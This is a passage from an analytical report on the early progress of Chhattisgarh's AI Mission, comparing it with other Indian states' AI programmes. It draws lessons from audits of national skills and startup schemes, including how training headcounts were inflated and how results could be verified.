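Six weeks after the approval, the article presents the Mission mainly as something to come. It states the government's hopes, and a publicity officer has no reason to discuss delays, but an official would probably have put a first lab or a first group of trainees in the headline if there had been one to show.

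Rathore also called the programme the "Chief Minister AI Mission", its name in the February budget, rather than the Chhattisgarh State AI Mission. The IT department has used a third name, CGAIM. Anyone looking for the Mission's orders, tenders or payments will need to search for all three names, in Hindi and in English.

### The steering committee

The steering committee first met about 14 weeks after the cabinet's decision. Chief Secretary Vikas Sheel chaired the meeting at Mahanadi Bhavan, the government's headquarters in Nava Raipur. Apna Chhattisgarh reported the meeting early on 11 November, so it probably took place the day before. No other outlet seems to have covered it, and there is no sign of an official release.

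The headline repeats the target of 1.5 lakh government employees and adds only that the five centres of excellence will open in the state's "divisions, including Raipur". Chhattisgarh has five divisions (groups of districts under a commissioner): Raipur, Durg, Bilaspur, Bastar and Surguja. The committee therefore probably plans one centre for each. It is not clear which towns and institutions will host the centres, when they should open, or who sits on the committee besides the chief secretary.

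One centre per division would be fair to the regions, but it would make good centres harder to build. Raipur has a National Institute of Technology and an International Institute of Information Technology nearby. Durg division has an Indian Institute of Technology at Bhilai, and Bilaspur has a central university. Bastar and Surguja have engineering colleges but few AI researchers. A centre that cost ₹20 crore, as Kerala's do, would have ₹4 crore a year for equipment, salaries and projects. That could pay for a small team, but its members would have to be willing to move to Jagdalpur or Ambikapur, the main towns of Bastar and Surguja.

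The state could deal with this by giving each centre work that suits its location. A Bastar centre could record and transcribe Gondi and Halbi speech, which researchers in Bhilai cannot easily do without speakers of those languages. The institute in Bhilai could supply the computing specialists and supervise students. A general AI centre in Jagdalpur, with the same courses and equipment as the one in Raipur, would have more trouble finding staff and partner companies.

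A week before news of the meeting, central minister G. Kishan Reddy opened seven centres of excellence at NIT Raipur. Their fields include AI, space research, critical minerals and tribal health, according to Apna Chhattisgarh. They are probably separate from the Mission's five centres, which had yet to open according to the November headline. The committee may still choose NIT Raipur to host the centre for Raipur division. If so, it should fund something the institute lacks, such as help for local startups, rather than rebrand an existing centre.

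### Training with Google

Chhattisgarh was already planning large-scale AI training before the cabinet approved the Mission. In spring 2026 the Raipur district administration signed a letter of intent (usually non-binding) with Google. Indian Masterminds' *Chhattisgarh Launches “AI-Enabled Education Campaign” to Transform School Learning* reports that the campaign is to give AI certificates to more than 2 lakh teachers, starting in Raipur district and then spreading across the state. Google for Education, the company's division for schools and colleges, will let teachers use its online platforms for free.

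The first workshops were for 200 teachers. Reaching 2 lakh teachers in groups of that size would take 1,000 rounds, so most will have to earn their certificates online. A free online course can reach a teacher in a remote school if she has a good connection, but completing it does not show whether she later uses AI well in class. It is not clear how many teachers have received a certificate so far.

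Google for Education signed a memorandum of understanding with the state's higher education department on 23 November. Patrika's *Raipur* (2026) reports that the first workshop was for more than 500 teachers and officials from 22 colleges in Raipur district, and more than 50 staff from the department's directorate. The department's staff are due to have ten more classroom sessions, with online training where they need it.

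The lessons cover everyday work. Lecturers can use AI to plan classes, explain difficult subjects, prepare material in several languages and give students feedback. Office staff can use it to write letters, prepare documents and analyse information. Higher education minister Tankram Verma told participants that AI can give wrong information and that they should check the information before using it in teaching or administration.

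It is unclear whether any of this counts towards the Mission's targets. Indian Masterminds does not mention the Mission, the spring campaign came before the cabinet's decision, and the November agreement belongs to a different department. But the cabinet has not published a definition of "government employees", and a broad one would let the state add teachers to the Mission's total later.

The campaign's 2 lakh teachers outnumber the 1.5 lakh employees in the Mission's target, although some may work in private schools. If most work for the state, Google's certificates alone could meet the target, even if the Mission trained no land, health or pension officials. The November workshop would contribute much less, since its 550 or so participants equal about 0.4% of the target. Even if each of the ten later sessions trained as many people, the total would be about 6,000, or 4%.

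The state has a good reason to use free training. At the ₹1,500 per person assumed earlier, courses for 1.5 lakh employees would cost ₹22.5 crore, which the state could instead spend on longer courses for officials who make decisions about residents. This reason is weaker if Google's courses replace those longer ones.

Google also has a commercial interest in the training. Teachers who learn on its products are more likely to ask their schools and colleges to use them, and Google may later charge a high price for access that is now free. The training would be more valuable to the state if participants also tried a competing product or an Indian model.

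### The State Data Governance Committee

Officials trained to write letters with AI may send residents' personal data to outside companies. An officer might, for example, paste a complaint containing a resident's name, address and medical condition into a public chatbot and ask for a polite reply. The department needs a rule on this before the training ends, and preferably an approved tool that staff can use instead.

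Chhattisgarh now has a body that could write such rules. The State Data Governance Committee first met at Mahanadi Bhavan on 27 November, apparently also under the chief secretary. Apna Chhattisgarh lists the subjects as keeping government data safe, sharing it smoothly between departments, and implementing the national data protection act. The act's main duties begin in mid-May 2027, less than six months after the meeting.

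For the Mission's AI services, the committee's most important decision will be how departments share records. The land department, for example, could send its whole register to the pension department, which would then hold far more personal data than it needs and would have to update its copy whenever land changed hands. Alternatively, the pension department's software could query the land department's system about whether an applicant owns more than a certain amount of land, and the system would return "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

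The second method exposes less data and always uses the latest record, but it requires the land department to keep its system running and correct mistakes quickly. The committee will have to decide who is responsible when two departments' records disagree. If the records spell a resident's father's name differently, that decision could determine whether she gets her pension.

Startups would need separate rules. A company building a crop forecasting tool can probably use harvest totals for each village without farmers' names, and the state could publish those totals. A company that wants individual records should have to explain why totals are not enough. Unless the state decides on these rules, the July plan's promise of datasets will do little for local companies.

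The two committees could easily delay each other. The steering committee might order an AI service before the data committee has decided whether departments may share the records the service needs. If the chief secretary chairs both, he can at least decide which acts first.

### Money, tenders and public reaction

There was no sign of a tender under the Mission by early December. This is only weak evidence that the state has bought nothing, since a department can use an existing contract or advertise a purchase under another name. But 100 labs will need many computers, and a purchase of that size would normally be open to competing bidders.

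It is not clear whether the IT department has issued the Mission's guidelines, whether the finance department has released any money, or whether any startups have been selected. Selection would normally come after the guidelines, because startups need to know who may apply and what support they can receive.

These delays could cost the Mission money, because unused spending authority lapses on 31 March 2027. If the first year's budget is the ₹100 crore that the finance minister promised, and the Mission had spent nothing by early December, it would have to spend about ₹6 crore a week to use it all. Officials cannot spend money that quickly on centres of excellence, but they can on computers, so they may be tempted to buy them in March for labs that do not yet have a room or a teacher. Since hardware loses value even when unused, the state would do better to let some of the money lapse and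 ask the assembly for it again.

The Mission could still succeed after a slow start. Four months is a short time to write rules and choose hosts for a five-year programme, and the IndiaAI Mission spent only 3.5% of its original budget in its first full year. But Chhattisgarh's programme is much smaller and can copy rules that the central government has already written, so a similar delay would be harder to justify.

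Public reaction is hard to judge because almost all the news of the Mission in these months comes from the government, through Sao's briefing, Rathore's article and the account of the chief secretary's meeting. The views of the opposition Congress party and civil society groups are unclear. Members of the state assembly can put written questions to ministers. Residents would learn more about progress from a reply that gave the amount released, the number of labs open and the names of the supported startups than they have from these announcements.

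## Similar programmes in other states and their results

Maharashtra's cabinet approved an AI policy on 29 April 2026. The state hopes to attract ₹10,000 crore of investment by 2031, according to Mhamunkar (2026) in *Maharashtra Approves AI Policy 2026 Targeting ₹10,000 Cr Investment*, so the figure is not directly comparable with the ₹500 crore outlay of Chhattisgarh's Mission. The only public money mentioned in Indian Infrastructure's *Maharashtra approves AI policy with Rs 100 billion investment target* is ₹250 crore, the state's half of a venture capital fund for AI startups. Maharashtra also promises subsidies for machinery and help for 5,000 smaller firms that adopt AI, so it will presumably spend more, but the total is not clear.

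Uttar Pradesh's cabinet approved an AI mission in October, with AI centres in every district and training for five lakh young people, according to Jagran's *यूपी के सभी जिलों में खुलेंगे AI सेंटर*. Free Press Journal reports a budget allocation of ₹225 crore, while *Uttar Pradesh Govt to Set Up 65 Data and AI Labs* (2026), a news item from the stockbroker Angel One, gives an outlay of ₹2,000 crore. Both figures could be right if the ₹225 crore is for one year, though at that rate the state would need almost nine years to spend ₹2,000 crore.

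Madhya Pradesh's chief minister, Mohan Yadav, announced an AI mission at the New Delhi summit in February. Lokmat Times' *Madhya Pradesh to launch State AI Mission* (2026) lists many plans but no budget.

| | Chhattisgarh | Maharashtra | Madhya Pradesh | Uttar Pradesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Approved August 2026 | Approved April 2026 | Announced February 2026 | Approved October 2026 |
| Public money | ₹500 crore | ₹250 crore for a startup fund, total unclear | Unclear | ₹225 crore budgeted, perhaps ₹2,000 crore in all |
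| Period | Five years | To 2031 | Five years for main targets | Unclear |
| Startups | More than 300 | ₹500 crore fund, half of it state money | More than 500, with seed grants | Unclear |
| Training | 7.5 lakh people | 2 lakh people | Certificates, no number | 5 lakh people |
| Computing | No GPUs of its own announced | 2,000 GPUs | GPU clusters, no number | Unclear |
| Safety rules | Policy with audits promised | Ethical AI framework promised | Audit and privacy standards promised | Unclear |
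| Progress | Steering committee met in November | GPU facility still in preparation in May | 30 national data labs agreed in January | 3 national labs open and 49 more approved by January |

### Adjusting for size

The next table shows the money per person, using rounded population projections of 24 crore for Uttar Pradesh, 13 crore for Maharashtra and 16 lakh for Goa. Goa has a ₹250 crore AI policy that would help up to 600 small and medium firms adopt AI, according to Business Standard's *Goa's AI leap* (2026).

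| State | Money counted | Per resident | Share of residents to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goa | ₹250 crore, period unclear | ₹1,560 | Unclear |
| Chhattisgarh | ₹500 crore over five years | ₹166 | 1 in 40 |
| Uttar Pradesh | ₹2,000 crore, period unclear | ₹83 | 1 in 480 |
| Maharashtra | ₹250 crore, startup fund only | ₹19 | 1 in 650 |

Chhattisgarh's outlay is generous by the standards of the larger states. Madhya Pradesh, which had a state budget of ₹4.21 lakh crore in 2025-26, would need to spend about ₹245 crore a year on AI to match Chhattisgarh's planned share of its budget.

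The training targets differ much more. Chhattisgarh plans to train a share of its population 12 times as large as Uttar Pradesh's and 16 times as large as Maharashtra's. Uttar Pradesh also has another programme, AI Pragya, which aims to train ten lakh young people, according to Free Press Journal's *Yogi Govt Targets 1 Million Youth Training Under AI Pragya Program* (2026). If the two programmes train different people, Uttar Pradesh will reach one resident in 160, a quarter of Chhattisgarh's share. This gap is another sign that most of Chhattisgarh's courses will have to be short.

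Chhattisgarh has little reason to copy Maharashtra's GPU facility. At the average price that suppliers charge the national programme, running 2,000 GPUs all year would cost about ₹203 crore, roughly twice the Mission's average annual budget. News On AIR (2026) reported that Maharashtra was still creating its facility at the end of May. The national programme's GPUs already have too few users.

Madhya Pradesh plans a cheaper scheme that would suit Chhattisgarh better. In this "sandbox", startups would test AI tools with government departments for a limited time, and startups whose tools work would get a faster route to a contract. In Chhattisgarh, this would build on the purchasing rules that the state has already relaxed for startups.

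None of these programmes is old enough to show whether its trainees found work or its startups survived. Telangana and Tamil Nadu started earlier, but Inc42's *UP Launches ‘AI Pragya’ To Train 10 Lakh Youth In Emerging Technologies* gives no results for either. The national programme also contributed a lot to the progress in Madhya Pradesh and Uttar Pradesh. The Press Information Bureau describes Madhya Pradesh's 30 labs as part of the IndiaAI Mission's plan. Better evidence comes from older national schemes that also set training targets and gave public money to startups.

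### The national skills scheme

The Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY), or Prime Minister's Skill Development Scheme, began in July 2015. The central government released ₹10,194 crore for its three phases up to 2022 and aimed to certify 1.32 crore people. The scheme certified 1.10 crore, or 84% of the target, which looks like a reasonable success.

The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) examined that number in *Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025). The report combines an analysis of the scheme's database with checks in eight states, four of which border Chhattisgarh, and visits to 90 training centres.

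The database had a field for each trainee's bank account because everyone who earned a certificate was due ₹500. In the second and third phases, this field was blank, zero or otherwise empty for 94.53% of people (90.66 lakh of 95.91 lakh). Some of the other entries were numbers such as "123456", and one account number was listed for more than 2,000 people.

An empty field does not prove that a trainee was invented. The skills ministry replied that it had made the field optional because it could pay people through Aadhaar, the national identity system. But by October 2024 it had paid only 64% of them. More than 34 lakh people had not received their ₹500, a total of at least ₹170 crore.

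The auditors also emailed 4,330 people who had earned certificates between 2019 and 2021 to ask about their courses. More than a third of the emails bounced, and only 171 people replied. Of these replies, 131 came from a single email address or from training providers' addresses. That left 40 usable replies, less than 1% of the people contacted. The ministry said that many trainees were farmers or building workers who were unlikely to have email. That is a fair point about email, but the same database also listed more than ten lakh people who shared mobile numbers with other trainees.

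According to *Skill Development under PM Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (Choudhary, 2026), a PRS Legislative Research summary of the audit, only 13% of training batches since 2018 met the requirement for Aadhaar-based attendance checks. Records also showed the same inspector in different states on the same day.

### How many trainees found work

PMKVY issued certificates for short-term courses, which taught new skills, usually for 200 to 600 hours, and for "recognition of prior learning", which tested people who already had a skill and involved little or no teaching. The auditors measured job placement only for the short-term courses and some special projects, where 23.18 lakh of the 56.14 lakh people certified (41%) found work.

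The rate was 17% in the first phase, 51% in the second and 13% in the third. The ministry blamed the pandemic for the low rates. That may explain much of the third phase's low rate, but the first phase ended years before the pandemic.

Results were worse in the part of the scheme that states ran themselves. These are the figures for the four audited states that border Chhattisgarh:

| State | Certified | Found work | Share |
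|---|---|---|---|
| Jharkhand | 16,611 | 3,015 | 18.2% |
| Maharashtra | 63,574 | 8,091 | 12.7% |
| Odisha | 7,557 | 805 | 10.7% |
| Uttar Pradesh | 71,236 | 12,616 | 17.7% |
| All four | 1,58,978 | 24,527 | 15.4% |

Even these numbers may be too high, because Uttar Pradesh's own agency had no record of the 12,616 jobs. The auditors found that Odisha had no plan for placing trainees and had not checked whether training companies could find them work. The state also spent only ₹7.39 crore of the ₹27.71 crore it received, according to ThePrint's *Email ID ‘abc@gmail’, ‘111111’ as bank A/C*.

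These rates do not apply directly to Chhattisgarh's Mission because PMKVY's short courses were mainly for unemployed people and dropouts. The Mission will train students, many of whom will not look for a job for years, and officials who already have one. The weaknesses in record-keeping and supervision are more likely to recur.

### How the target changed the training

PMKVY's managers had a large target and too little money for proper courses, and Chhattisgarh's outlay suggests it will face the same problem. In June 2018 they learned that the planned short-term courses would need another ₹6,600 crore. The scheme's steering committee cut the target for courses and special projects in the centrally run part from 39.5 lakh people to 29.95 lakh. It raised the target for recognition of prior learning, which costs much less per person, from 40 lakh to 67.92 lakh.

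The ministry said it also wanted to reach the many skilled workers who had no certificate. This was a legitimate aim, since a certificate may help a mason with 20 years' experience, but it meant that the total combined people who had spent months in a classroom with people who had sat a short assessment.

The cheapest version led to the worst abuses. From late 2017, "best-in-class" employers could certify their own workers. One of them, Neelima Moving Pictures, certified 33,493 supposed employees in eight states, including Chhattisgarh, for jobs such as actor and dancer. Its LinkedIn page listed two to ten employees. The firm submitted the same photographs as evidence for batches in different states. Another organisation supplied a press report of an event on a nonexistent date, 31 February 2020.

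The ministry called the duplicate photographs human error and said it had found no financial irregularity because the money went directly to candidates. The auditors were right to reject the payments as proof of training, because a payment shows only that someone had an account. It doesn't show that the person learned anything or worked for the employer who signed the certificate.

PMKVY's steering committee decided in 2015 to meet every two months, but it met only once a year from 2018 to September 2022, which made such problems harder to catch. The date of the second meeting of Chhattisgarh's steering committee will give an early indication of how often it will meet.

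The audit also found problems that could affect data labs in colleges and training institutes. In January 2022 the ministry began using schools and colleges as "skill hubs". The auditors sent a questionnaire to 1,267 government institutions, and 761 answered. About 21% lacked the necessary facilities, 24% had trouble finding trainers because of low pay, and 27% had difficulty with recruiting participants or with the timetable. The scheme paid a trainer ₹2.4 lakh a year for 120 trainees. Someone who can teach Python and data work can usually earn much more in a private company.

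### The government's reply and the IT ministry's schemes

Skills minister Jayant Chaudhary responded to the audit in parliament in February 2026. KNN India's *Corrective Steps Taken To Strengthen PMKVY After CAG Observations* (2026) reports that the ministry has introduced identity checks, face recognition for attendance and a unique number for each trainee. The ministry has also suspended or blacklisted some providers and recovered money where it could.

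These changes address weaknesses in the programme, but they had not fully worked when the auditors checked the fourth phase in October 2024. Of 9.45 lakh certified people, more than 2.72 lakh had no email address and over 3.08 lakh had one that appeared more than once.

Chaudhary also cited more favourable studies. In a 2020 NITI Aayog evaluation, 94% of surveyed employers were willing to hire PMKVY trainees. The Indian Institute of Public Administration evaluated the second phase and reported that about 70.5% of candidates had found work in the field they wanted. In a 2025 study of the fourth phase, 77% of short-course trainees said they were satisfied.

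These findings are more compatible with the audit than they seem, because employers who are willing to hire trainees may not do so, and a satisfied trainee may still be unemployed. The 70.5% figure is harder to reconcile with the auditors' 51% for the same phase. It may cover only people who found jobs, or come from a sample of trainees who were easier to reach than average.

The IT ministry, which also runs the IndiaAI Mission, has had similar problems. An audit of its training schemes from 2018-19 to 2022-23 found that 4.88 lakh people had trained in electronics design and manufacturing. Of these, 3.40 lakh earned a certificate and a quarter of those found work, ThePrint reports. That is about 85,000 people, or 17% of everyone trained.

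The schemes followed trainees for three months instead of the required year, according to Rediff Money's *CAG Flags Gaps in MeitY Skill Development Programs* (2026). In FutureSkills PRIME, a scheme for retraining IT workers, few people enrolled in the advanced paid courses, and a lack of industry recognition discouraged learners. A third scheme, for disadvantaged districts, could not find training companies for several of them, so nobody there registered. Districts in Bastar could easily have the same problem, and a statewide total of six lakh students would not reveal it if colleges in Raipur and Durg made up the difference.

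### Public money for startups

There is much less evidence on startup support. The closest national model is the Startup India Seed Fund Scheme, which began in April 2021 with ₹945 crore for four years. The government funds incubators, which select young firms and pay them to build prototypes, test products or enter a market. An incubator can get up to ₹5 crore in three or more instalments, each tied to a milestone, according to the *Guidelines for Startup India Seed Fund Scheme* from DPIIT, the central department that also keeps the register of startups.

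By 31 October 2024 the scheme had selected 213 incubators and approved ₹902.74 crore for them, according to the Ministry of Commerce and Industry. That is 96% of its money, or about ₹4.2 crore per incubator. These figures are commitments to incubators and don't show how the startups fared. Incubators took on 656 startups in the scheme's first two years, Inc42 reported. An official said that feedback from incubators and startups was "good", but people who receive public money have a reason to praise the programme.

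DPIIT ordered a review. In 2023 Outlook India reported that the National Institute of Financial Management, a training institute under the finance ministry, was assessing the scheme's effects. It is not clear what the institute found, and as a government body it is only partly independent of a scheme run by another ministry.

Other reviews have relied on surveys and interviews. IIPA used both to evaluate a group of government schemes, one of which offers ₹30 lakh over three years to startups founded by members of the Scheduled Castes, groups that historically faced caste exclusion. These methods can show whether grants arrived late or mentors were useful, but not, on their own, what would have happened without the grant.

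The seed fund has better measures than a simple count. According to the government website myScheme, officials choosing incubators consider how many of each incubator's startups survived for two years, raised further investment or earned more than ₹1 crore in the past year. Chhattisgarh could publish the same figures for the firms it supports. It would have to start early, because a startup that joins after August 2029 will not have a two-year record when the Mission ends.

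Survival rates can still mislead, since a good selection panel picks firms that would probably survive anyway. Suppose 600 suitable startups apply and the state supports 300 of them. After two years, 240 of the supported firms (80%) and 225 of the others (75%) are still trading. The state could announce 240 successes, but its support would account for at most about 15 of them. At the ₹25 lakh per startup assumed earlier, each extra survivor would have cost ₹5 crore.

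Even this comparison works only if the two groups were similar at the start. The fairest method would be to draw lots among applicants who pass a quality check. With 300 firms in each group, a gap of five percentage points could be due to chance, so the state should compare sales, jobs and investment as well. If it cannot find 600 suitable applicants, it could support some firms a year later than others and compare the two groups during that year.

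### What a headcount misses

The number of people trained is cheap and quick to collect, and it shows whether a programme is operating at all. It may be enough for a one-hour introduction to AI. But when it is the only target, officials and training companies can reach it in ways that help nobody.

| Problem | Example from the audits | A measure that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Courses become shorter or easier | PMKVY moved towards certificates that required little teaching | Hours taught, cost per person and marks in an outside exam |
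| One person counts several times | Repeated registrations in the IT ministry's schemes | Number of different people, not enrolments |
| Training did not happen | Reused photographs and faulty contact details | Calls to a random sample of trainees |
| Nobody uses the skill | 41% of PMKVY course graduates found work | Work or further study a year later |
| Poorer areas are left out | No registrations in several disadvantaged districts | Results for each district, and for women and tribal students |

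The calls need not be expensive, because a random sample of 400 trainees is enough to estimate a statewide figure to within about five percentage points, provided most of them answer. If callers reach 300 people and 240 confirm that they took the course, the true share of the sample is between 60% and 85%, depending on the 100 people nobody reached. The state should publish that range rather than report that 80% of those reached confirmed their training. Many wrong phone numbers would in themselves be a reason to inspect the training company.

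If Chhattisgarh paid companies by results, it would still need to check those results. PMKVY held back the last part of a provider's fee until trainees had jobs. In Kerala, auditors tested the claims of two providers by asking three employers about 49 supposed recruits. The employers had hired only five. The letters and pay slips for the others were false, and the state recovered ₹22.33 lakh and blacklisted the providers. PMKVY's fourth phase no longer ties training to placement, though the ministry says it will follow trainees for a year. Chhattisgarh could still tie part of the fee to jobs and check claimed jobs against employers' provident fund contributions. This would cover many formal jobs but miss most informal ones.

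The 1.5 lakh government employees already have jobs, so it would be better to test them on old applications whose correct outcome is known than to measure job placement. Trainers could give each pension officer 20 cases, including four in which software has matched the applicant to someone else's land record, and count how many of the four the officer catches.

The state cannot train all these employees at once, so it could easily test the course fairly by choosing at random which offices go first and comparing their officers with those still waiting. If trained officers caught 60% of the false matches and waiting officers caught 45%, the course would have improved detection by 15 percentage points. If both groups caught 45%, the state could change the course before paying to train the next one lakh people.
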